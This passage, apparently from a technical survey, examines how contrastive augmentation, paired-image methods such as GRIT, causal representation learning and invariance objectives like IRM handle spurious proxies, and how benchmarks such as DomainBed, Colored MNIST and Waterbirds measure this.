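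A tighter bound on mutual information did not help either. Tschannen and colleagues compared several functions for scoring how well two representations match. With one of their two estimators, the most flexible function gave a higher bound than the simplest, but its representations barely beat raw pixels, while the simplest function's were the best. When they trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to the same value of the bound, the convolutional ones gave clearly better representations. They conclude that the success of these methods depends heavily on the architecture and the form of the estimator. A further problem for learning intended features is that a shared background contributes to mutual information just as a shared animal does.

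### When a task needs what the augmentations erase

An augmentation that removes a nuisance from one task may remove the intended feature from another. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the example of telling red cars from yellow ones, which requires the colour information that standard augmentations discourage models from keeping. In one dataset described in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), distorting colours helps with most object categories but harms the representation of flowers, while rotating the images does the reverse.

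Sometimes no augmentation suits every task. Li and colleagues consider images of a digit on a background object. Removing the background would help an encoder learn the digits but make it useless for recognizing the background objects. They also found that, on photographs of faces, contrastive methods mainly learned features related to ethnicity and only partly learned those related to age and gender.

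Xiao and colleagues train a network with a shared base and several separate outputs, each invariant to all but one of the augmentations, so that they don't have to choose a single set of invariances. For instance, one output retains colour and another retains orientation. Joining the outputs gave the best results on all the tasks they tested. A later classifier can then use colour if the task requires it, but it must learn from its own training data whether colour is a nuisance.

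Invariance may also be only part of why augmentations work. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that engineers could make representations ignore colour completely by converting every image to grey. They generally don't, because many tasks need colour. The paper instead proposes that random distortions prevent any one feature from being a reliable shortcut, so the encoder has to learn others as well. On this view, an encoder trained with colour distortion may still keep a lot of colour information, so engineers can't assume that a standard augmentation has removed a nuisance feature.

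### Pairs designed to state an intention

Standard augmentations do little to make a classifier ignore backgrounds, since two crops of one photograph usually share the same background. An engineer can instead pair images with different backgrounds. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) describes three methods that train a classifier directly on such pairs. CoRe penalizes differences in prediction or loss between images of the same object with the same label. MatchDG learns which images from different environments to pair, then pulls their representations together. LAM requires each feature to contribute equally to the classifier's scores for both images.

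GRIT itself (short for Geometric Robustness Invariant Training) starts from a pretrained encoder and leaves it unchanged:

1. Encode both members of each pair and subtract one representation from the other. Call the difference for pair j δ_j.
2. Compute the matrix (1/k) Σ δ_j δ_jᵀ over all k pairs, which shows how much the differences vary in each direction.
3. Find the r directions in which they vary most.
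4. Remove those directions from every representation, and train a classifier on what is left.

A small example shows how GRIT differs from penalizing unequal predictions. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for background and one for shape. Pairs should differ only in background, but imperfect matching makes them differ slightly in shape too, so the average squared differences are 4 and 1. For a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂, the usual penalty is λ(4w₁² + w₂²). This penalty discourages using shape as well as background, and for any finite λ it may leave some weight on background. With r = 1, GRIT removes background completely and leaves shape unchanged.

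In practice the directions are only estimates. Bai and colleagues proved that, with enough pairs, the resulting extra error shrinks roughly as 1/√k and grows with the noise in the pairs. If r is too small, some nuisance directions remain, and if it is too large, GRIT may discard useful information. The theory also assumes that the intended features and the nuisances occupy separate linear directions, but an encoder may not separate them this way.

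Bai and colleagues tested GRIT with 256 pairs showing the same digit in both colours and 240 pairs showing the same bird over land and water. The table gives accuracy on new digit data, in which the link between colour and label is reversed, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training objective | Digits, no pairs | Digits, penalty | Digits, GRIT | Birds, no pairs | Birds, penalty | Birds, GRIT |
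|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Minimizing the worst group's loss | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

A few hundred pairs improved ordinary training by 51 points on the digits and 17 on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, however, minimizing the worst group's loss without any pairs did better than adding GRIT to ordinary training, and adding GRIT to that method raised its accuracy by only 2 points. Engineers also need a way to choose r. In these experiments, the validation data included group labels for the birds and separate colour environments for the digits.

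Training on pairs helps only with the nuisance features that differ between the two members of a pair. In UrbanCars, a benchmark of car photographs, the background and a second object are both proxies for the type of car. The next table compares ordinary training with and without GRIT, both when one of the two proxies stops matching the label and on the worst group overall.

| Pairs | Background changes | Object changes | Worst group |
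|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 that vary the background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 256 that vary the object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

When Bai and colleagues used only background pairs, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4% on images where the object changed, presumably because the classifier came to rely more on the object. Mixing the two types of pairs gave the best worst-group accuracy for the same number of pairs. Mixing helped less when the validation data was more like the training data.

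Image generators can now produce such pairs in large numbers. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use one model to find the object in each training photograph and another to paint four new backgrounds behind it. Two versions of the same photograph form a positive pair for InfoNCE. They then train a classifier to minimize the loss of the worst group. The classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. On two other benchmarks it was 81.7% and 87.4%, compared with 61.3% and 74.9% for ERM.

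The contrastive stage accounts for only a small part of the gain on Waterbirds. Without it, the same generated images and final training gave 89.6%. In the paper's own comparison, minimizing the worst group's loss on the original photographs gives 91.6%. The whole procedure therefore scores about one point higher on this benchmark than a much simpler method that uses the same group labels.

Editing backgrounds helps more when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed every water bird on land and every land bird on water from the Waterbirds training set. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%, and minimizing the worst group's loss gave 27.6%, because those two groups were missing from training. Their method cuts out each bird, pastes it onto the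 background from another photograph, and trains an ordinary classifier on the results, with no contrastive loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points higher than the next-best method's 79.1%. People supplied the information missing from the training set by marking the bird in 287 photographs, which were used to train a second network to separate birds from backgrounds.

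## Does causal representation learning recover the true causes?

Pasting a bird onto a new background works because someone has already decided that the model should ignore the background. *Causal representation learning* aims to find variables like the background from the data. It assumes that a few hidden variables, such as an animal's shape, the background and the lighting, produced each photograph, and that some of them influence others. Recovering these variables would remove one obstacle to using invariant causal prediction on photographs, and an engineer could then build a predictor from the intended ones.

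In symbols, X = g(Z), where X is the photograph, Z is the list of hidden variables, and g is the *mixing function* that turns those variables into pixels. Given only X, the method has to recover Z and, usually, the graph of which hidden variables directly cause which others.

### Two explanations of the same photographs

Let Z₁ measure an animal's shape, from camel-like to cow-like, and let Z₂ measure how green the background is. Suppose they are independent standard Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

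U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2.

U₁ and U₂ each have variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of Z₂ minus half the variance of Z₁, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are independent standard Gaussians, just like Z₁ and Z₂. A mixing function that rotates them back and then applies g produces exactly the same distribution of photographs, so we can't tell from any amount of data which pair is the real one.

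The choice matters because U₁ mixes shape and greenness equally, so a predictor built on U₁ depends on the background. U₁ and U₂ together still determine shape, because Z₁ = (U₁ − U₂)/√2, but nothing in the data identifies that combination as shape.

Other distributions don't help if g can be any smooth, reversible function, because we can stretch each variable into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and stretch the results back. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published this negative result for independent variables in 1999. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also holds in the harder case where the variables influence one another.

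### What breaks the tie

Several kinds of extra information can rule out the rotated pair:

- Suppose a second environment has greener backgrounds, with the average of Z₂ raised by 1, and the same mix of shapes. The averages of U₁ and U₂ both rise by 0.71. Anyone who knows that the environments differ in only one hidden variable can reject the rotated pair. A deliberate intervention on one variable gives the same information.
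- Two photographs of one animal on different backgrounds share Z₁ but differ in both U₁ and U₂. The content and style theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues relies on pairs like this.
- In a video, suppose Z₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with its own value in the previous frame and Z₂ has one of 0.9, with no influence between them. U₁ then has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous value of U₂, so the rotated variables do not evolve separately.
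- If shape affects only the animal's pixels and greenness only the rest, U₁ and U₂ each affect the whole image. A preference for sparse explanations, in which each variable affects few things, favours the original pair.

An *identifiability theorem* states when such information is enough. Many of these theorems require interventions that each change a single hidden variable, or a linear mixing function. Ng and colleagues proved one that requires neither. Its main assumptions are these:

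1. The mixing function is smooth, reversible, free of noise and the same in every environment.
2. Each hidden variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise.
3. The causal graph is the same everywhere. The functions and the noise may change, for several variables at once, and nobody has to know which ones changed.
4. Independences between variables reflect the graph and not a numerical coincidence.
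5. The environments differ in sufficiently varied ways. With only two hidden variables, one causing the other, this condition takes at least eight environments.

Under these assumptions, unlimited data determine the whole graph. To find the directions of the arrows, the proof first identifies a variable with no effects. Because that variable's noise is Gaussian and additive, the logarithm of the joint density is a parabola in it, with the same curvature whatever values the other variables take. A variable that has effects generally lacks this property, because it also appears inside the functions that produce those effects. The causes of the variable with no effects are the variables still directly related to it. The proof then removes that variable and repeats these steps on the rest.

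The hidden variables themselves remain partly ambiguous, because each is determined only up to a function of itself and its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. If a variable has no effects, all its direct causes qualify. Suppose habitat determines which animals live in a place, and the animal affects no other hidden variable. The theorem then allows the recovered "animal" variable to be a blend of animal and habitat, so a predictor built on it could still rely on the background habitat. If the animal caused the habitat instead, the recovered animal variable would not include habitat. Even in the ideal case, then, the guarantee may not separate an intended feature from a proxy that causes it.

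### An optical system with known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical experiment whose causes they controlled. Their apparatus was a closed tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the source's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. Sensors along the tunnel also record light intensity, the current drawn by the light source, and the filter angles.

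Simple physics relates the settings to the images. Pixel values are roughly proportional to the brightness of each colour until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to the squared cosine of the angle between them. Reflections at the edge of the image show the position of each filter. An ordinary supervised network trained on the true settings could recover all five from images it had not seen, so the images contain enough information to determine the settings.

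Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families:

- Contrastive CRL (the initials stand for causal representation learning) comes with a theorem for linear causal relations, Gaussian noise and a nonlinear mixing function. It needs one environment for each hidden variable, in which an intervention changes that variable alone. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, five with an intervention and one without.
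- Multiview CRL receives different measurements of the same moment and looks for the variables they share. One view was the camera image, another combined the current with four light readings, and the last two were the angle sensors.
- CITRIS receives a sequence over time and is told which variable, if any, an intervention changed at each step.

They scored contrastive CRL with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each true variable with a different learned one and averages the strengths of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. For the other two methods they used R², the share of a true variable's variation that the learned variables can predict. They also repeated every test with a simulator that produced nearly the same images as the tunnel, but without noise.

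| Method | Real tunnel | Noise-free simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | MCC 0.29 | MCC 0.89 |
| Multiview CRL | Finds the colours, misses the angles | Much the same |
| CITRIS | R² 0.09 | R² 0.12 |

Contrastive CRL did fairly well on the simulator, where its graph was wrong in two places. On the real images, its graphs could have at most ten arrows but were wrong in 7.6 places on average, and they varied widely between runs. The main difference between the two settings is noise, which the method's theorem and code do not account for. The newer theorem of Ng and colleagues also assumes noise-free mixing, so it would not cover the real images either.

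The multiview result is odder because the method failed to find the angles in the image, even though the angle sensors measure them almost directly. It did recover the colours, although the light readings don't determine them uniquely, which violates one of the method's assumptions. The same image network recovered the angles when trained with supervision, so it could represent them.

Since multiview CRL and CITRIS did about as badly on the simulator as on real data, real-world noise can't be the main reason for their failure. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings, reproduced experiments from the original papers, and got help from the developers of contrastive and multiview CRL, but they could not rule out that another architecture or more data would have worked. They also left out the model-selection procedure from the original CITRIS experiments because it requires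 the true values of the hidden variables. This makes the test harder for CITRIS, but anyone who needed the method would also lack those values. They chose methods partly by which ones had usable code, so the results are weaker evidence about the rest of the field.

In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated scenes, from falling balls to traffic, with known causal variables. On three kinds of still image, four methods trained without the true variables had average MCCs between 0.26 and 0.58, compared with 0.99 for a supervised model. Three of the four still had an R² of at least 0.84 for the variables as a group. Their representations contained most of the information about the variables but did not separate it into individual causes, which is the same problem as with U₁ and U₂.

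These scenes did not satisfy the methods' assumptions, and two of the methods are guaranteed to recover only groups of variables. The best of the four needs more environments than the standard scenes provide, and its MCC rose clearly when Chen and colleagues generated enough of them. So the theory helps predict performance in practice here. But an engineer with real photographs can't generate environments on demand and often can't check whether the existing ones suffice.

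### High scores without recovery

Even a high MCC may not mean that a method has separated the causes. Suppose one learned variable is 3Z₁ + 2Z₂ and the other is 2Z₁ + 3Z₂, so both blend shape with background. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, the MCC is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.9, the same encoder has an MCC of 0.98. Each blend now correlates strongly with shape because the background does too.

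Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied this problem with encoders they built by hand, so they knew exactly what each one recovered. An encoder that mixed all the factors reached an MCC of 0.97 when the factors were strongly correlated. They proved that such an encoder's score approaches 1 as the correlation does, and found that the bias grows with the number of factors. A proxy is by definition correlated with the intended feature in training, so a high MCC there doesn't show that an encoder has separated the two.

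They found other ways to get a misleading score:

- An encoder that kept one factor out of ten and dropped the rest had a perfect MCC, because the metric scores only the factors it can match.
- Pure noise scored 0.83 when the representation had half as many dimensions as there were test examples. With few examples and many dimensions, some dimension will match each factor by luck.
- DCI-D, a metric that measures whether each learned variable predicts only one factor, gave scores near zero to encoders that had kept all the information but mixed it.

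R² was more robust to correlation and noise, but it can't distinguish separated factors from a reversible blend of them. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a metric suits the claim and also reporting a random encoder's score. They did not study how often trained encoders produce these errors.

This kind of inflation cannot explain the low MCC on real images from the light tunnel. But it may have raised the 0.89 on simulated images, because Gamella and colleagues set the five inputs with a causal model that made some of them correlated.

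### Recovered variables and real actions

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that even if a method recovers the hidden variables and their graph, the resulting model may still make wrong predictions about what happens when someone acts on the system.

The example has two hidden variables, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and B is ½A plus noise. The training data come from the undisturbed system and from two actions. One raises the average of A to 1, which raises the average of B to ½. The other sets the average of B to 1 and makes B independent of A. With a linear mixing function, an existing theorem guarantees that these data determine A, B and the arrow from A to B, apart from the order and scale of the variables. A third action then makes A and B both average 1. Judged by A alone, this looks the same as the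 first action, so the model predicts an average of ½ for B, which is ½ too low.

A defender of the model can reply that the third action also changed B directly, so it was not an intervention on A. But if the only evidence for this is the failed prediction, the same reply could excuse any failed prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this problem is general. They list four reasonable-looking rules for deciding which real actions count as which interventions. One rule says that an action counts as an intervention if it produces exactly the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that accepting all four rules makes the definition of an intervention circular, so that every model that fits the undisturbed data makes correct predictions about interventions.

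A recovered variable may also combine quantities that have different effects. In a simplified model of heart disease, adding one unit of LDL cholesterol raises the risk score by 2, while adding one unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1. Either change raises total cholesterol by one unit, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on the mix of LDL and HDL added. In observational data, a one-unit difference in total cholesterol goes with a difference of ½ in the score, which matches neither effect.

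Identification can still be useful. Jørgensen and colleagues show that if every action people might take changes only one hidden variable, models recovered up to order and a reversible rescaling of each variable predict the effects correctly, given a suitable rule for interpreting actions. But this assumption covers all future actions, and the training environments cannot establish it. For a predictor, the familiar condition is that nothing acts on the label itself. If B is the label and a new hospital resembles the third action, predicting B from its true cause gives a biased answer.

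### Inferring which invariance applies

An engineer may not need every hidden variable. It could be enough to know which kind of invariance suits the data, and Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn this during training. Their method, SaCRL, considers three conditions on a representation φ(X):

- φ(X) is independent of the environment within each class, which they assign to cases where the label causes the input.
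- The label is independent of the environment given φ(X), which they assign to cases where the input causes the label and a hidden variable affects the input.
- φ(X) is independent of the environment overall, which they assign to a third structure, in which a hidden variable affects the label and part of the input.

SaCRL measures how badly the current representation violates each condition, using HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence. A condition with violation V_k gets a weight proportional to exp(−βV_k), and the training penalty is close to the smallest violation. With violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20, the weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30 at β = 1, and 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero at β = 50. Training starts with a low β and raises it, so the weight gradually concentrates on one condition.

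SaCRL is based on the idea that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, while satisfying a wrong one reduces accuracy. On synthetic data from the three structures, it chose the right structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 examples. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

But a proxy can satisfy one of the conditions too. In Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in both training environments, so a model that reads only colour nearly satisfies the third condition. SaCRL still selected the first condition, which excludes colour, in 92% of runs. Its accuracy in the environment with reversed colours was 45.2%, clearly better than ERM's 27.2% and IRM's 21.3% but below the 50% expected from guessing.

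Behnam and Wang say IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong invariance. This is hard to accept, because digit shape has the same relation to the label in both environments and so also satisfies IRM's condition. IRM did far better in the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, so differences in the training set-up seem a more likely cause.

The method also did best on three collections of images that vary in style or source. Each figure below is the average accuracy when one style or source is left out of training.

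| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| IRM | 62.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| CIRCE | 61.4% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| SaCRL | 64.3% | 78.7% | 59.6% |

Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the invariance penalty by accuracy on the test domain, and ERM has no such setting. They also kept the pretrained image network fixed. When they trained the whole network, with photographs as the missing style in PACS, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. They attribute the similar scores to the network's earlier training on similar photographs. They did not report this comparison for the other styles.

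On PACS, SaCRL chose the first condition when the researchers left out paintings or sketches and the second when they left out photographs or cartoons. Behnam and Wang take this as evidence that the method responds to the data, but how labels relate to images presumably doesn't depend on which style is left out. A statistical test also rejected all three conditions in every case, so SaCRL was only choosing the least violated one.

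## Do invariance objectives beat ordinary training on unseen domains?

Researchers usually test performance on unseen domains by holding back one domain during training. The PACS dataset, for example, contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *leave-one-domain-out testing*, researchers train a model on three of the styles and measure its accuracy on the fourth. They repeat this for each style, then average the four accuracies.

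Choosing the training settings for an invariance objective is difficult. The objective includes a penalty with weight λ, and when λ is zero it is the same as ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). Raising λ usually lowers accuracy on the training domains, so an engineer who chooses λ by that accuracy will tend to choose a small one. An engineer who chooses it by accuracy on the test domain has used data that were supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) argue that any rule for choosing settings assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and that a method that doesn't specify such a rule is incomplete.

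### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine training methods (including ERM) and three rules for choosing settings. For each method and test domain, they trained models with 20 random combinations of settings and used each rule to choose one combination. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets and over the three environments of Colored MNIST.

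| Rule: choose the settings with the best accuracy on... | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unused examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| each training domain in turn, after training on the others | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

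No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that ERM did better because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might also benefit from these.

The Colored MNIST results show how much the selection rule matters. When the environment with reversed colours is the test, colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. When either of the other environments is the test, the training data includes the reversed one, so colour agrees with the label only about half the time in training. Shape, which is right 75% of the time, is then the better predictor for ordinary training to use. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close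 to what both methods scored under the first rule. Some of IRM's 20 combinations did much better, as its 70.2% in the last row shows, but the first rule did not select them because relying on shape lowers accuracy on the training domains.

### Newer tests on mammograms and text

DomainBed is from 2020, but a more recent medical test had a similar result. In *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect breast cancer using five datasets from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus, then tested the networks on data from Egypt and Sweden.

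The table gives the *AUC*, which is the chance that a model scores a random cancer case higher than a random case without cancer. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is less informative because cancer is rare in the Swedish data. With the ConvNeXt network, IRM had the highest accuracy on the Swedish data (98.9%, against 97.9% for ERM) even though it barely distinguished cases with cancer from those without. On the Egyptian data, accuracy was 79.4% for ERM, 72.9% for V-REx and 61.8% for IRM.

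| Training method | ConvNeXt, Egypt | ConvNeXt, Sweden | ResNet, Egypt | ResNet, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, fully tuned | 0.832 | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| IRM code with the penalty set to zero | 0.798 | 0.669 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| V-REx | 0.785 | 0.596 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| IRM | 0.709 | 0.580 | 0.436 | 0.495 |

Papers on invariance often use the second row as their ERM baseline. With the ResNet, V-REx does worse than properly tuned ERM, but it would look like an improvement over that baseline.

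IRM also did badly on new patients from the American datasets used in training, with AUCs of 0.590 and 0.604 for ConvNeXt, compared with 0.797 and 0.746 for ERM. So it didn't trade accuracy at familiar hospitals for accuracy at new ones. Vo and colleagues attribute IRM's poor performance to underfitting and unstable optimization. Their results are good evidence that IRM is hard to train on whole mammograms, but weaker evidence about whether it reduces reliance on proxies, because we don't know whether any proxy's relation to cancer changed between the training and test sites.

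A text study from November 2026 controlled this directly. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added proxies to three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They created the proxies in three ways:

- The label determines the proxy. The researchers inserted a word linked to the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
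- A hidden variable influences both the label and the proxy. The proxy misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- The researchers chose which examples to keep, so that a feature already in the data matched the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

They then reversed each proxy in the test data. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, followed by IRM.

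| Source of the proxy | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM outperformed ERM in all nine comparisons on data where the proxy's relationship to the label was reversed. On data where the proxy still worked as in training, IRM's accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's. IRM's advantage on the reversed data tended to grow as the researchers made the two training environments more different, and disappeared when the environments were identical.

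Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a natural proxy, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM.

The gain was less clear when the proxy had a meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers used the name Morgan Freeman as a proxy for positive opinions and Adam Sandler for negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

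The main results warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy on out-of-distribution data, similar to the last rule in the DomainBed table. In their search over penalty weights, ERM beat IRM in all 12 settings with a hidden common cause, which conflicts with both the main results and the paper's own description of the search.

### Do the benchmarks punish reliance on a proxy?

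IRM did best where researchers had deliberately reversed a proxy, but most DomainBed datasets have no such reversal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues described a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. When researchers train many different models and plot each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on a new distribution, the points lie close to a rising line on many benchmarks. The best models on familiar data are therefore also the best on new data. We might conclude that proxies rarely do harm in practice, since a model that relied on one should do well on familiar data and badly on new data.

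In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the pattern appears because the test domains don't change the proxies enough for relying on them to reduce accuracy.

A small example shows how much a domain must change before ignoring a proxy improves accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In training, an intended feature and a proxy each equal y plus independent noise of variance 1. One classifier uses only the intended feature, and the other uses the sum of both.

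| The proxy in the new domain | Accuracy with the intended feature | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|
| y + noise, as in training | 84% | 92% |
| 0.7y + noise | 84% | 89% |
| 0.41y + noise | 84% | 84% |
| Noise only | 84% | 76% |
| −y + noise | 84% | 50% |

A benchmark whose test domain resembled the second row would favour the classifier that uses the proxy, even though the proxy had lost almost a third of its strength. Using the proxy becomes a disadvantage only if its strength falls below about 41% of the original or the variance of its noise rises above 3. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, states more generally that a test is reliable if the proxy's correlation with the label reverses in the new domain, or if its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues prove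 that accuracy on the line disappears when a test can reveal reliance on proxies.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. If the test hospital also took many of its X-rays after treatment, a model that looked for tubes would still score well, but it would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

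Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets. They argue that such datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a method removes reliance on proxies. Colored MNIST meets their condition for a suitable test because it reverses the link between colour and label. They also found that proxies were a concern in Civil Comments, a text dataset of online comments. They recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that changed relationships in the real world, and they warn against averaging results across datasets. For example, when settings were chosen on the test domain in DomainBed, IRM's average was only 0.3 points above ERM's, even though IRM led by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST.

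*NICO++*, a separate benchmark, supports part of this criticism. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the NICO++ measurements showed earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

However, if a proxy's correlation with the label rarely reverses in real domains, a benchmark that rewards using the proxy may simply be realistic. That depends on whether the average score hides groups of cases where using the proxy does harm.

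### Failures hidden by the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data.
2. Record which test-domain examples each model classifies correctly.
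3. Search for a subset of those examples, of a fixed size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. On these examples, models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
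|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on the subset, which contains more than three-quarters of the data. The signs can differ because large gains on the remaining examples can outweigh small losses on the subset. For example, a weaker model might be right on 70% of the subset and 60% of the other examples, while a stronger one is right on 68% and 90%. The stronger model's overall accuracy would be 73%, compared with 68% for the weaker one, even though it is slightly less accurate on the subset.

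A search over so many examples could find an unusual subset by chance, so the researchers made several checks. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method was not just finding hard cases. The pattern also held, though more weakly, when the search and the final evaluation used different families of network.

Some subsets make sense to a human reader. In the wildlife data, the excluded images tended to show centred animals in daylight, while the selected ones included partly hidden animals and infrared images. In the X-ray data, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But using language and vision models to describe the subsets gave inconsistent results.

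A negative correlation also doesn't prove that a proxy caused it. If the selected examples have wrong labels, a better model will disagree with those labels more often and appear to do worse. Wrong labels could matter for the 250 PACS images, but it is harder to believe that most of the X-rays are mislabeled. OODSelect measures ordinary variation between models, not the effect of invariance objectives, so it doesn't show whether IRM or V-REx would do better on these subsets.

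### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Varied training data can make the intended feature a better predictor than the proxy, even for ordinary training (ERM). In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) trained models on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested them on the environment with reversed colours.

| How often colour agrees with the label in training | ERM | V-REx | IRM |
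|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 15.2% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 49.4% | 57.4% |

Colour predicts better than shape in the first version but not in the second, where it is right only 70% of the time on average. ERM's accuracy rose by 21 points with no change to its objective. It was still well below the 64.5% of a model trained on grey images, and swapping the colours in the test images still changed its accuracy a lot. IRM gained more from the varied environments and depended less on colour. (Its 15.2% in the first version is far below its score in the original experiment.)

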